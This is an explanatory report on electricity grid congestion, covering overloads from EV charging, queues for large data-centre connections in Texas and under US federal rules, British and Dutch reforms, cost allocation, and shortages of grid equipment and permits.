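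Charging timed to spot prices becomes a problem only once electric cars are common. When a quarter of cars were electric, it caused hardly more overloads than present charging habits. When half were electric, the resulting overloads affected 16% of customers.

The spot-price results are an upper limit. The model assumes that every house with an electric car optimises its charging and knows future prices and journeys perfectly. It also lets cars charge at up to 11 kW, while the logged cars averaged 4.7 kW. A transformer counts as overloaded if it is overloaded for even one quarter-hour in a year. Across all customers, spot-price charging caused an average of 110 overloaded quarter-hours a year, or about 28 hours, and the power tariff cut this to less than an hour and a half. Transformers can tolerate some overloads like these, as the short-term ratings in Ireland show.

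The study probably understates the load in dense cities, though. In the model, only people in houses respond to prices, while those in flats keep their present charging habits in all three cases. The model also leaves out public chargers. Even so, 31% of city customers were served by an overloaded transformer under spot-price charging.

Price signals can also help. Perotti and colleagues cite a study of a Norwegian network with 856 customers, where charging on arrival exceeded thermal limits once 18–27% of cars were electric. Charging at the cheapest hours raised the threshold to 36%, and only a schedule that accounted for the network's limits could accommodate every car. The result probably differs from Sweden's because the networks have different amounts of spare capacity in the evening and at night.

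Fixed cheap hours can also move the peak to another time of day. In *Smart Charging Impact Analysis using Clustering Methods and Real-world Distribution Feeders*, Shrestha, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,500 feeders of Baltimore Gas and Electric, a Maryland utility, into seven groups and simulated one real feeder from each up to 2035. Under their timed tariff, enrolled drivers did not charge between 5 p.m. and 9 p.m. On a mainly residential feeder, this lowered the 9 p.m. peak, but once 30% of drivers had enrolled, the highest load moved to 5 p.m. Enrolling half of them did not lower the peak any further.

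On the largest feeder, the timed tariff did not lower the peak with half of drivers enrolled, while a scheme that spread charging across the night cut it by 22%. On a mainly commercial feeder, the tariff raised the cost of transformer upgrades by 3%, because the shifted charging overloaded several larger transformers.

### How many feeders need upgrading?

Shrestha and colleagues project that more than 35% of the transformers on their feeders will be overloaded by 2035. Small transformers that serve a few homes reach their limits most often. Most of the lines have enough capacity, and voltage problems are minor.

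*Impact of electric vehicle charging demand on power distribution grid congestion* (Li and Jenn, 2024) is an earlier study that covered all of California, though with less detail inside each feeder. It examined more than 5,000 feeders belonging to the state's three largest private utilities. Li and Jenn used a model of where people drive, a model of who buys electric cars, and records of about 6.5 million charging sessions. For each feeder, they added the hourly charging to the existing load on the busiest day of each month and compared the total with the feeder's capacity.

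Li and Jenn estimated that charging would overload 7% of California's feeders in 2025, 27% in 2030, 50% in 2035 and 67% in 2045, when the state would have more than 24 million electric cars. The upgrades would add about 25 GW of capacity and cost US$6–20 billion, or 10–40% of what the utilities have invested in their distribution networks. Li and Jenn still expect rates per kWh to fall slightly because the utilities would sell more electricity. Their later brief, *Balancing Electric Vehicle Adoption with Grid Stability in California* (2025), raises the estimates slightly, to 68% of feeders and US$7–22 billion.

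Feeders with mainly home charging needed 16 GW of the original 25 GW and were most likely to be overloaded around midnight. Feeders with mainly public charging needed 9 GW and were most often overloaded in the late afternoon. None of the few feeders with mainly workplace charging were overloaded.

In a city of flats, the load on the network depends partly on what replaces home charging. When Li and Jenn assumed that only households in single-family houses could charge at home, the capacity needed fell from 25 GW to 22 GW. When they instead assumed that all public charging was rapid, it rose to 53 GW. Moving drivers from home to slower public or workplace chargers can therefore relieve the network, but moving them to rapid hubs could easily strain it further. *The Equity Challenge* (2025), another brief by Li and Jenn, finds that dense residential areas face the greatest risk of congestion,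 partly because their feeders serve more people with less spare capacity.

The gap between 67% of feeders in California and 0.5% of customers in Sweden has several causes. Swedish local networks are unusually strong because they have to supply many electrically heated houses. In mainly residential areas with houses, the typical transformer peaks at only 36% of its rating. The Swedish model also counts only home charging, while the California model includes public and rapid chargers. The studies also cover different equipment. A feeder can have spare capacity while a small transformer connected to it is overloaded, as Shrestha and colleagues found in Maryland.

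Shrestha and colleagues also criticise the California estimate for overlooking where and when people charge and what else the feeders carry. This is only partly fair because Li and Jenn did match hourly charging to the existing load on each feeder. But for Southern California Edison, which serves the greater Los Angeles area, they had only one capacity figure per feeder. They also did not calculate how the added load would flow within each feeder, so their results cannot show which cables or local transformers would need replacing. The 67% is best read as a sign of how widespread upgrades may be if nobody manages charging.

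### How long chargers wait for a connection

Some charging sites have waited more than two years for power. In a filing to the state regulator, Southern California Edison (2026) reported that connections under its electric-vehicle charging programme took an average of 571 business days from application to power, with a median of 518. Ordinary service connections averaged 171. The figures come from projects in 2023–2025 and include time the utility spent waiting for customers and permits.

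The regulator, the CPUC, has since set targets of 182 calendar days on average and 335 at most. These count only the steps that the utility controls, after it has approved the application. Guidehouse's *September 2025 Biannual Energization Report Review* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimated how long those steps took for charging projects:

| Utility | Completed charging projects | Average time under the utility's control (Guidehouse) |
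|---|---|---|
| Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), northern California | 86 | 113 days |
| Southern California Edison | 17 | 350 days |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 15 | 515 days |

The samples are small, many of the projects began before the targets existed, and Guidehouse judged the data too incomplete for a firm conclusion. Southern California Edison's own figure for 2025 looks better, at 150 business days, but it covers only two charging projects. It counts only projects that applied after mid-September 2024 and finished by the end of 2025, which excludes any slower ones.

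Limited grid capacity explains only some of the connection delays. Southern California Edison also blames permits, negotiations over the right to cross private land, shortages of transformers and switches, and city bans on digging up newly paved streets. At PG&E, only 15 completed connections of all kinds, less than 1% of the total, needed upgrades to add capacity further up the grid. That figure probably understates the share for large charging sites, because it excludes every project still waiting for such an upgrade.

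Lorry depots are more likely than ordinary charging stations to need new substations or other complex upgrades. Canary Media's *California’s backlogged grid is holding up its electric truck dreams* reports that a group of charging companies and manufacturers asked for a two-year limit on completing such upgrades for large depots. The regulator instead based its limits on the utilities' past average times, which the companies consider much too long. NRDC, an environmental group,  welcomed the 182-day target for ordinary charging stations as a 49% improvement in *California Adopts Nation’s First Deadlines for Utilities to Connect EV Chargers*, but said the decision did not go far enough.

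Evidence of grid delays for chargers is thinner in New York. *New York picks Brooklyn startup “it’s electric”* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the kerbside expansion will take three years. *JFK Park EV Fast-Charging Hub Breaks Ground Near New York’s JFK Airport* (Karadzova, 2026) reports that construction of a rapid hub on a 2.6-acre site beside the airport began in September 2026. Neither schedule shows how long the wait for power was. The city's clearest dispute over local capacity concerns batteries, which also draw power from the grid when they charge. Con Edison says too many battery projects would overwhelm its network and raise costs, while developers accuse it of protecting its profits, according to Canary Media's *A fight between Con Ed and developers is slowing NYC’s battery buildout*.

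## What happens between asking for a connection and getting power?

A household that wants a car charger may need only a quick check of the local transformer. For a large data centre, engineers have to test whether the network could still supply it after a fault, and the test often produces a list of things to build. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, for example, applies its full procedure to customers of 75 MW or more, which it calls large loads. Other operators use different thresholds.

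### From application to power

Suppose a developer wants 100 MW for a data centre near Dallas. It applies to Oncor, which owns the lines and substations there, and Oncor passes the details to ERCOT. The application gives the location, the maximum demand and how quickly demand will grow. The developer must also show that it controls the land and put up financial security. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* gives the amount as US$50,000 per megawatt, or US$5 million for this project.

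Engineers then add the 100 MW to a computer model of the future grid and remove one component at a time, as the N-1 rule requires, to see what overloads. They also simulate the first seconds after a fault, when a data centre may suddenly disconnect from the grid. For this they need a model of the site's electrical equipment, and many developers struggle to supply a usable one. By August 2026 ERCOT (2026) had checked 290 such models and found about 18% acceptable on first review. A developer whose model is not acceptable has 24 days to correct it before ERCOT removes the project from the study.

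The study produces a list of upgrades, with costs and dates. Some upgrades, such as the site's substation and the line that feeds it, serve only the new site. Others, such as a larger transformer at a substation that several towns share, may be many kilometres away. Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process* describes a plan to tell each developer how much capacity it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. Our developer might learn that it can have 40 MW in 2028 and the other 60 MW in 2030, once a new line is ready.

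If the developer accepts, it signs an interconnection agreement, which fixes what it will pay and what financial security it must provide. The developer then gives Oncor notice to proceed. Oncor orders the equipment and starts building, usually while the developer builds the data centre.

Even a finished site cannot draw power until ERCOT has included it in a stability assessment. ERCOT runs these assessments four times a year. A project that hoped for power in the first quarter of 2027 had to meet the entry conditions by 1 August 2026, and one aiming for the second quarter had until 1 November. Missing a deadline by a day can delay a project by three months. After the assessment, ERCOT approves the site for energising, which is when the operator connects it to live wires. Demand then grows as the developer installs computers.

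### The queue for power plants and the queue for customers

Power plants need connections too, and they wait in a separate queue. American writers call both lists "the interconnection queue", and press reports often confuse them. Oncor (2026) publishes figures for each:

| | Power plants and batteries | Large customers |
|---|---|---|
| What the study tests | Whether the network can carry power away from the site | Whether the network can deliver power to the site |
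| Active requests at Oncor, 30 June 2026 | 552 | 737 |
| What they are | 46% storage, 39% solar, 8% wind, 7% gas | About 282 GW of data centres and over 16 GW of other industry |

Adding the queue of power plants to the queue of customers gives a meaningless total, because one represents possible supply and the other possible demand. A solar farm that gives up its place frees capacity to send power out of an area, which rarely helps a data centre that wants to bring power in. Batteries both draw and send power, so they may need to be tested for both.

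The queues for power plants and large customers affect each other. If a region has too few power plants, a customer may have to wait even where the local wires have room. But reforming one queue does not automatically speed up the other. In 2023 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told grid operators to study proposed power plants in groups and favour those ready to build, but there was no equivalent national rule for large customers.

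### Five requests for 200 MW of headroom

The order of applications can determine who pays and who waits. In a hypothetical case, five data centres, A to E, each apply for 100 MW in a part of the network with 200 MW of spare capacity. The network company studies them in the order they applied. A and B fit. C would overload a transformer after a fault, so it triggers an upgrade that costs US$90 million and adds 300 MW, enough for C, D and E.

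If the company charged C the full cost for being the first to need the upgrade, D and E would get their capacity free. Suppose instead that the three share the cost equally, at US$30 million each. Then A withdraws, and the company has to study the others again:

| Requests still in the queue | Fit within the 200 MW | Need the upgrade | Cost to each that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | A, B | C, D, E | US$30 million |
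| B, C, D, E (A withdraws) | B, C | D, E | US$45 million |
| B, C, E (D withdraws too) | B, C | E | US$90 million |
| B, C (E withdraws too) | B, C | None | – |

A's withdrawal lets C connect without waiting for the transformer, but it raises the cost for D and E by half. If D refuses to pay, E has to cover the whole US$90 million and may well leave too. If E does leave, nobody needs the transformer. Had the company ordered it after the original study, it would have bought equipment for customers that later withdrew.

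Real studies take longer than this subtraction because the five sites would probably connect at different substations, and removing one changes the flows on every line around it. Each new study can take months, and another developer may drop out in that time.

Many operators now study requests in batches to reduce this repetition. A batch study tests all five requests together and can divide the capacity and cost among them, so a project's share depends less on whether it applied a week before its neighbour. Withdrawals still change the results, so a batch works much better if developers who are unlikely to build leave before the study starts.

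### Speculative and duplicate requests

Many developers apply before they have a customer. A place in the queue can make land much more valuable, so a developer may secure an option on a field, ask for a 500 MW connection and hope to sell the package to a technology company. Others have a real project but apply in several places, intending to keep whichever site gets power soonest. Both practices are rational when an application costs little and the wait is long. A longer queue also gives everyone else a reason to apply earlier and more often.

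Duplicate requests can create an apparent shortage. If A to E were five candidate sites for one data centre, the developer would need only 100 MW, and the existing 200 MW would be ample. But the network company would see requests for 500 MW and plan a US$90 million upgrade. It can spot duplicates in its own area fairly easily, but a developer may also have applied to another company or in another state. Texas now requires some developers to disclose any substantially similar requests.

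Nobody knows how much of the total is speculative. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) reports that James Burke, who runs the power company Vistra, blamed developers' speculation for overstated queues across the United States, especially in Texas. His remark is more credible because Vistra sells electricity and would gain from strong demand, but he gave no estimate of the real figure.

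### The Texas queue

Requests for power can far exceed what the existing grid has ever supplied, as Oncor's queue shows. By November 2026, data centres had requested 293 GW from the company, according to WBAP's *Oncor Eyes Bigger Texas Grid Buildout* (2026), up from about 210 GW at the end of September 2025 (Oncor, 2025). The 2026 total is nearly nine times the highest demand Oncor has ever served, 33.3 GW, which it reached in the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Sempra Adjusted Q3 Earnings Rise* (2026) puts that record 6% above the previous one.

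Most of this will not be built, at least not soon. When the queue stood at about 200 GW, Oncor's chief executive, Allen Nye, said that about 20% of it had signed contracts or counted as "high-confidence load", Utility Dive reported. That is about 40 GW, still more than Oncor's record peak, so even without the rest of the queue a developer could expect the company's network to double. As in Ireland, though, such sites would take years to fill.

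Oncor says its base spending plan for 2026 to 2030 includes large customers' connections only once the projects have passed certain development milestones, so the plan does not cover the full queue. The company expects its next five-year plan to be about 20% larger, a far smaller increase than the growth in requests.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had connection requests for about 474 GW in August 2026, more than five times the state's record peak, and data centres made up about 90% of them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects*. ERCOT had already begun to sort the requests through Batch Zero, a one-time study of the projects that seemed most advanced. Developers submitted about 205 GW for the study, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). ERCOT classifies each project as base load, studied load, or load that does not qualify.

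Far fewer projects were close to receiving power. ERCOT listed 17 large data centres and cryptocurrency sites that had completed every step except its final approval and might have connected by the end of 2026. Their combined peak demand would reach 6.6 GW over five years, about 1.4% of the 474 GW.

### The Texas audit

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to verify every data centre in the connection process before letting it proceed. ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency sites of 75 MW or more approval to start drawing grid power. Factories could still connect, as could data centres between 25 and 75 MW, although ERCOT planned to survey those data centres too. In April it had counted 157 data centres and cryptocurrency sites in that range, totalling about 8.8 GW.

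The checks mostly concern whether a developer has committed money and signed contracts. Under the original rules a signed declaration was often enough, but the audit lets ERCOT ask for documents:

| What the developer must show | Original proof | Further evidence ERCOT may seek |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the site | Deed, lease, purchase agreement or option | Site design |
| Orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive | Signed declaration | Purchase orders and delivery schedules |
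| A customer for the power | Signed declaration | Supply agreement, or a contract with the company that will use the site |
| A builder | Signed declaration | Construction contract |
| Financial security | Confirmation from the network company | Letter of credit or bank statement |

The exact list depends on how a project qualified. ERCOT also planned to visit some of the sites due to receive power before April 2027. Developers that fail the checks or do not reply lose their place in Batch Zero. ERCOT had already received 41 requests for exceptions in July and did not plan to advance 21 of them because the projects lacked a qualifying network study.

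The cost of the pause is disputed. Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that the research firm BloombergNEF had warned it could cost projects up to US$15 billion. But if only 6.6 GW had reached the last step, little of the 49.8 GW could have connected in 2026 anyway. ERCOT's Chad Seely also told regulators that the operator had planned similar checks for later in the study, so some of the work is only happening earlier than planned. The timing was partly political. Data centres had become an issue in the November elections, in which Abbott was a candidate, and the pause ensured that no large data centre would connect before the vote.

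ERCOT planned to file its findings on 10 December 2026, a week before a meeting of the state regulator. Focal News' *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reported on 7 December that they were expected later that week. As of August, ERCOT had not asked to move the 9 April 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero study itself, but said it did not yet know how the delay would affect the study.

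The audit should remove projects with no land, money or customer. It will be less useful for predicting how much power the remaining projects will use, because a developer with a signed contract and a half-built substation can still lose its tenant.

### The federal orders of June 2026

ERCOT's grid is largely separate from those of neighbouring states, so Texas sets most of its own rules. Elsewhere in the United States, FERC regulates transmission between states. On 18 June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to defend their rules for connecting large customers or propose better ones. The six are PJM, which covers Virginia and much of the mid-Atlantic; MISO and SPP, in the centre of the country; and the operators for California, New England and New York (FERC, 2026).

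FERC issued show-cause orders, which made a preliminary finding that the existing rules might be unfair and left each operator to respond. The law firm Baker Botts cites a lack of clarity as one reason for that finding. The orders do not change any rule by themselves, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) explains. The operators and the companies that own their lines had 60 days to reply, until 17 August, according to Coffey (2026).

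Climate Solutions Law (2026) lists better network studies and clearer costs among the themes common to all six orders. Both would help in the example of the five data centres, where D and E cannot plan properly until they know how A's withdrawal will affect their bills. FERC also asked the operators to report how they would find enough power plants for the new demand, since a faster queue for customers achieves little if the region cannot generate the power. The reports were to include dates for any votes and filings.

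The six operators started from different positions. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) notes that FERC had approved a special study process for large customers at SPP in January 2026 and a conditional version in June. In December 2025, FERC had told PJM to write clear rules for customers located beside power plants. A single national rule might have been simpler for developers who work in several regions, but it would have interfered with these arrangements.

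The orders apply only to the regional operators, as Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) points out, and utilities in much of the south-east and west do not belong to one. The orders are also unlikely to do much for a charging hub in Brooklyn or Los Angeles, because it would normally connect to the local distribution network, which state regulators oversee.

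### Britain's readiness tests

Britain has gone further in abandoning first come, first served. In April 2025 the energy regulator, Ofgem, approved a new system run by the National Energy System Operator (NESO). A project now gets a firm connection date only if it passes a readiness test, usually by showing that it has rights to the land. Power plants and batteries must also fit the government's plan for how much of each technology the country needs, and where. NESO announced the reordered queue in December 2025.

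The reform dealt mainly with the queue for power plants. Data centres that connect to the transmission network have to show readiness, but the government's plan sets no limit on their total capacity, so the second test does little to restrict them. Meanwhile, Ofgem found that connection requests from customers rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. In early 2026 it counted about 140 proposed data centres with a combined demand of some 50 GW, compared with a national peak demand of about 45 GW.

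Ofgem responded by asking for views on stricter entry tests and larger financial commitments for customers. The government also wants some strategically important projects to move ahead, including those in its AI Growth Zones. These aims conflict because readiness tests favour projects that can be built soonest, while strategic priority lets the government favour a less advanced project. A well-funded speculator can also pass a land test easily, since an option on a field may cost very little compared with the value of a connection.

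### Who pays for the upgrades?

The developer normally pays for equipment that only its site will use. The dispute is about who pays for shared upgrades, such as the US$90 million transformer. A network company can charge the customers who triggered the work or add the cost to everyone's bills over several decades.

Those who favour sharing the cost argue that a new line or transformer strengthens the grid for others and may outlast the data centre. A large, steady customer can also lower other people's bills by paying part of the network's fixed costs, as E3 argued. And if whoever is next in the queue must pay the whole cost, they may abandon a useful project because of their position.

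The objection is that households would pay for equipment they did not need. Abbott said data centres "must not pass costs on to Texas families". The method Texas has long used to divide transmission costs could allow this. Large customers pay according to their demand in four short periods, when the system reaches its peak in each summer month. A data centre that switches to its own generators then can avoid much of the charge, leaving other customers to make up the difference. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, required the regulator to review the method. It also set disclosure and curtailment duties for loads of 75 MW or more, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

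Sharing the cost can benefit other customers if the data centre opens and stays. If it never opens, they get the bill without the extra revenue, so protection against the project failing probably matters more to households than exactly how the cost is divided.

A deposit gives only limited protection. At US$50,000 per megawatt, D and E would together have deposited US$10 million, one-ninth of the price of their transformer. The deposit may discourage speculative requests, and a regulator's lawyer, Jessie Horn, described it as an incentive to ask for the right amount of power. To cover the full risk, the network company needs further security that rises with its spending. With that security, if E left after the company had spent US$60 million for E, the company could recover that amount from E's bank.

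Oncor held about US$5.9 billion in collateral from power plants and large customers in August 2026, up from US$2.8 billion the previous November. It says it holds the money to reduce the risk that ratepayers cover the cost of cancelled projects. Even if all of it came from large customers, it would average less than US$20,000 for each megawatt in their queue. Oncor has spent little or nothing on most of those projects, so the risk to ratepayers is smaller than the low average might imply. The average also suggests that many of the customers have yet to commit much money.

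Collateral covers the cost of construction, but a data centre can also open and then use much less power than it promised, so some regulators require a minimum payment. In 2025 Ohio approved a tariff under which new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve for up to 12 years. A site that reserved 100 MW and used 30 MW would still pay for 85 MW. AEP Ohio's list of data centre requests then shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Such a large drop suggests that many developers had asked for power they were not prepared to pay for, though some may have moved their projects to states with easier terms.

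## Why does new grid capacity take longer to build than a data centre?

When a network study shows that a customer needs another transformer or line, getting it often takes longer than building the customer's own site. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* puts the time to plan, permit and complete new grid infrastructure at five to 15 years, compared with one to three years for a data centre and one to two for vehicle charging. In *If electricity and data are the ‘new oil’*, Engel, writing as head of the energy business at the consultancy DNV, gives four to ten years for a grid connection in many regions and two to three to plan and build an AI data centre.

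A data centre usually occupies a single plot, and if the seller asks too much or the neighbours object, the developer can buy land elsewhere. A network company has much less choice because it has to reinforce the part of the network that is full. A long line may also cross the land of dozens of owners, any of whom can delay it.

### Eight years before construction starts

Building a high-voltage substation takes many steps. Planners forecast demand and compare ways of meeting it. They look for a site and cable or line routes, negotiate with landowners and apply for permits, which opponents may challenge in court. The network company orders equipment and builds the substation. Finally, it switches off parts of the existing network to connect the substation.

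High-voltage projects in the Netherlands take eight to ten years on average, and some take more than 12, according to the climate minister's letter to parliament, *Voorzienings- en leveringszekerheid energie* (Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei, 2025). Most of that time passes before building starts. The Dutch renewable energy association (NVDE) reports in *Groei wachtlijsten voor netaansluiting vlakt af; nog werk aan de winkel* (2026) that permits and the search for space often take eight years. The sector aims for two years of talking and two of building.

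NVDE's members would gain from faster connections, but its figure is consistent with the official ones. Eight years of preparation and two of construction add up to the ten-year average for a new high-voltage station in the Landelijk Actieprogramma Netcongestie's *Derde voortgangsrapportage* (2026), a progress report from the national programme on grid congestion. Preparation is slow in other countries too. The IEA found permitting to be the main cause of delay to transmission projects, particularly in advanced economies, according to NS Energy's *bottlenecks threaten power grid upgrades*.

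The ministry and TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, examined about 100 projects to find out where the time went. One common problem was deciding who should decide. For lines of 110 to 150 kV, the local municipality starts out in charge, although the line serves a much larger area and the municipality may lack the staff to handle it. Moving a difficult project up to the province or national government took too long. The table lists other causes of delay and how much time the government hopes to save:

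| Step | Cause of delay | Planned change and expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Early studies | TenneT did them one after another | Do them in parallel: 7–16 months |
| Choosing a site | Planners study many alternatives for a long time | Drop weak candidates sooner: 1–3 years |
| Buying land | Negotiations over price, often followed by court cases | Use one method of valuation: 6–12 months |
| Permits | Limits on nitrogen pollution delay some projects by 3–12 months | Exempt emissions from construction: 6–12 months |
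| Appeals | Two levels of court, which can take years | Allow appeal to one court only: 6–18 months |

Together these changes would save three to eight years, though the ministry warns that the savings cannot simply be added up. Cutting a ten-year project to four years means saving six, so nearly every change would have to work well. The estimates are also uncertain. In 2025 the ministry expected choosing between sites earlier to save at most a year, while the 2026 progress report gives a range of one to three years. With the older figure, even the best results at every step would save just under six years.

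Some of the changes depend on decisions by other institutions. The nitrogen exemption needs EU agreement. The government also concluded in September 2025 that the highest administrative court could not hear grid cases sooner, because housing cases have priority. Some of those homes may then have to wait for a grid connection, like the one in Hillegom.

Appeals can delay a project even if they fail. A network company may be legally allowed to build while an appeal is pending, but it often waits until the permit is final because a court could overturn the permit before then. The government and TenneT are studying whether the most important projects could start earlier.

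A new grid station in the Zuidplaspolder, between Rotterdam and Gouda, took more than ten years and opened in May 2026, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Voorzienings- en leveringszekerheid energie* (2026). The area was one of the first in the Netherlands to run short of capacity. In the Utrecht region, the planned expansion slipped from 2029 to at least 2033 and perhaps 2035 (Bontenbal's parliamentary questions, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2025), a delay longer than most data centres take to build.

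### Construction and planned outages

Crews have to connect new equipment to a network that people are using. To connect a transformer, they usually switch off part of the substation, and the operator still wants the network to be able to withstand a fault while they work.

If crews switch off one of the substation's three 60 MVA transformers and the operator assumes that another could fail, only 60 MVA, or 57 MW, remains. The area's peak is 100 MW, so the work has to wait for a period when demand stays below 57 MW. If a data centre were already drawing a steady 20 MW from the same substation, everyone else's demand would have to stay below 37 MW. Steady loads therefore shorten the periods in which crews can expand the network. The operator can sometimes move customers to a neighbouring substation for a few weeks, but in a congested area that substation may also be full.

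### Lines, city substations and street cables

The time and cost depend heavily on which part of the network needs the work:

| Type of work | Time | Example of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line or high-voltage station | Eight to ten years on average in the Netherlands | US$275 million for Con Edison's six-mile underground line in Queens, with substation upgrades |
| City substation | Usually less, though the site and permits still take long | About US$1 billion for a substation and feeders that Con Edison considered in Brooklyn in 2014 |
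| Local feeder or transformer | More than two years from application to power for charging sites at Southern California Edison | US$0.24–0.8 million per megawatt in Li and Jenn's estimate for California |

These projects differ in size, so their costs give only a rough idea of scale. The Queens line works out at about US$46 million a mile. Con Edison avoided the Brooklyn expense for some years by paying customers to reduce demand.

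Underground lines cost more than overhead lines because the cable is more expensive and has to be buried. An overhead wire can be bare metal because the air around it insulates and cools it. A buried cable needs thick insulation, and carrying the same power may require more or larger cables. In a city, crews also have to dig around water pipes, gas mains and older cables, keep traffic moving and repair the road afterwards.

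Land is the other large expense. A new Dutch high-voltage station can easily cover 15 football fields, or about 11 hectares, which is enough land for roughly 1,000 homes at 100 homes per hectare. The company can make a city substation far smaller by sealing the switches in metal chambers filled with insulating gas, and it can put the whole station inside a building. That saves land but raises equipment and construction costs, and the neighbours may still object.

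At lower voltages, construction now takes less time than the preparation for it. Dutch companies assemble medium-voltage stations from ready-made parts, which has cut building time considerably. They still completed only 36 in 2025, the same number as in 2024. According to the programme, the total time remains long because of the search for sites and the legal procedures.

The companies laid a third more medium-voltage cable in 2025 than the year before, 2,424 km compared with 1,812 km. But new medium-voltage connections fell from 1,540 in 2021 to 614, because the grid lacked the capacity to supply more customers.

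Street-level work is simpler, but there is a lot of it. At the end of 2025, Dutch companies were upgrading the low-voltage grid in 1,298 neighbourhoods. Only 177 had reached construction, and the companies had finished 20 that year. They installed 2,183 street transformers in 2025, up from 1,352 in 2024. They expect to need about 50,000 more, which would take 23 years at the 2025 rate.

To speed up grid construction, contractors now work on a whole neighbourhood at a time. They close streets to traffic and often switch off the cables while they work, which is safer and lets them lay more cable each day. The network companies have also asked suppliers for ideas to make the work ten times faster. But they still need sites and municipal permits for street transformers, which limits the pace.

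### Transformers, switchgear and workers

Grid equipment now takes much longer to obtain. An IEA survey of leading companies found that cables took two to three years to buy and large power transformers up to four, almost twice as long as in 2021. Direct-current cables, which some long-distance links use, took more than five years. Electrifying Canada's *Securing Canada’s Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026) gives a similar figure of two to four years for a large power transformer.

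Estimates of price increases vary more. Electrifying Canada finds that the prices of transformers, cables and switchgear (the switches and circuit breakers that control and isolate equipment) have each risen by more than 50% since 2020. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026), an opinion piece by a company president, puts the rise for transformers at about 80% in five years. The IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* reports that transformer and cable prices almost doubled in four years. The estimates cover different countries and products, which probably explains much of the gap.

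Demand for transformers has grown faster than factories could expand. American demand for substation transformers rose by 116% between 2019 and 2025, according to figures Dunlop cites from the research firm Wood Mackenzie. Gordon (2026), in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, expects the US shortage to last through 2030 despite new factories. Building a transformer takes special skills and some work by hand, and each utility orders to its own design, so a factory cannot easily make long runs of identical units.

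Materials are scarce too. The United States has only one producer of the special steel used in transformer cores. It imports most of its transformers, and tariffs have raised the price of the imports and of the metals that American factories need. A missing part can also delay an otherwise finished transformer. In *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, Patel (2026) reports two-year waits for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry a conductor through a transformer's metal casing.

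Data centres add to these shortages because they buy transformers and switchgear for their own sites. Hubbell, an American supplier, reported that data centres' purchases of electrical equipment had risen 80% since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). This is only one supplier's figure, but a technology company in a hurry can probably outbid a utility that has to justify its spending to a regulator.

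The wait for a transformer matters most when a network company needs little else. To add a fourth transformer to a substation with an empty bay, the company may need no land and few permits, so the completion date could depend on delivery. For a new station that takes eight years to site and permit, a four-year wait need not add delay if the company orders halfway through. But ordering before it has a permit is risky, because the project may change or fail, and a transformer made to one design may not suit another site. Standard designs would reduce that risk, and TenneT has begun to use them for some stations.

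Grid projects and data centres both need electricians and engineers. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that shortages of skilled labour threaten even data centres backed by large technology companies. Grid projects also need planners and lawyers in local government. The Dutch government has set aside €22.5 million over five years for a pool of experts to help municipalities and provinces with complex projects, and expects this to save six months to a year on each project.

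### Why companies seldom build ahead of demand

A network company could avoid much of the wait by building before customers apply, but regulators have traditionally discouraged this. The company earns a return on what it builds and recovers the cost through customers' bills over several decades, so it has a reason to build too much. Regulators therefore ask for firm evidence that customers will use an asset before letting the company charge for it.

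In the example of the five data centres, if financing and upkeep cost 8% a year, finishing the US$90 million upgrade five years early would cost customers US$7.2 million a year, or US$36 million in total. Split among a million customers, that is about US$7 each per year. If the data centres were never built, customers would pay much more, because the charges would continue for decades.

Building late also does harm that doesn't appear on anyone's bill, since 300 MW of customers would have to wait five years or go elsewhere. Regulators can see an idle transformer much more easily than a factory or housing estate that nobody built. But forecasts of data centre demand have been poor. AEP Ohio's list of requests shrank by more than half once developers had to promise to pay, so a company that had built for the original list would have wasted a lot of money.

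Denmark offers some evidence for building grid capacity early. Ember, an energy think tank that supports faster grid investment, reports in *Grids for data centres* that the Danish transmission operator, Energinet, was already preparing high-voltage substations for data centres in 2017. Danish data centre capacity then grew by 26% a year for five years. Cheap electricity and a cool climate also attracted developers, so the substations don't explain all of this growth.

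Countries that build grid capacity early can also run short of it. Ember reports that Denmark's grid is filling up in key areas and expects growth to slow to 12% a year. In Belgium, where the transmission operator had planned for data centres, network companies have raised concerns about a sharp rise in applications. Some of these seem to come from developers who could not get connections in the Netherlands or Germany. A country that builds early may therefore attract unmet demand from its neighbours as well as the growth it planned for.

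Rules have begun to change so that grid investment can start earlier. Under the European Union's 2024 electricity market reform, regulators must allow for investment ahead of demand when they set network charges. New York's regulator opened a case on proactive planning in 2024, so that utilities can propose upgrades for expected vehicle charging and electric heating before individual customers apply. In Britain, Ofgem introduced quicker approval in 2022 for a group of large transmission projects and let companies begin some spending before it had settled the full cost. These projects mainly carry offshore wind power, so they help a full city substation only indirectly.

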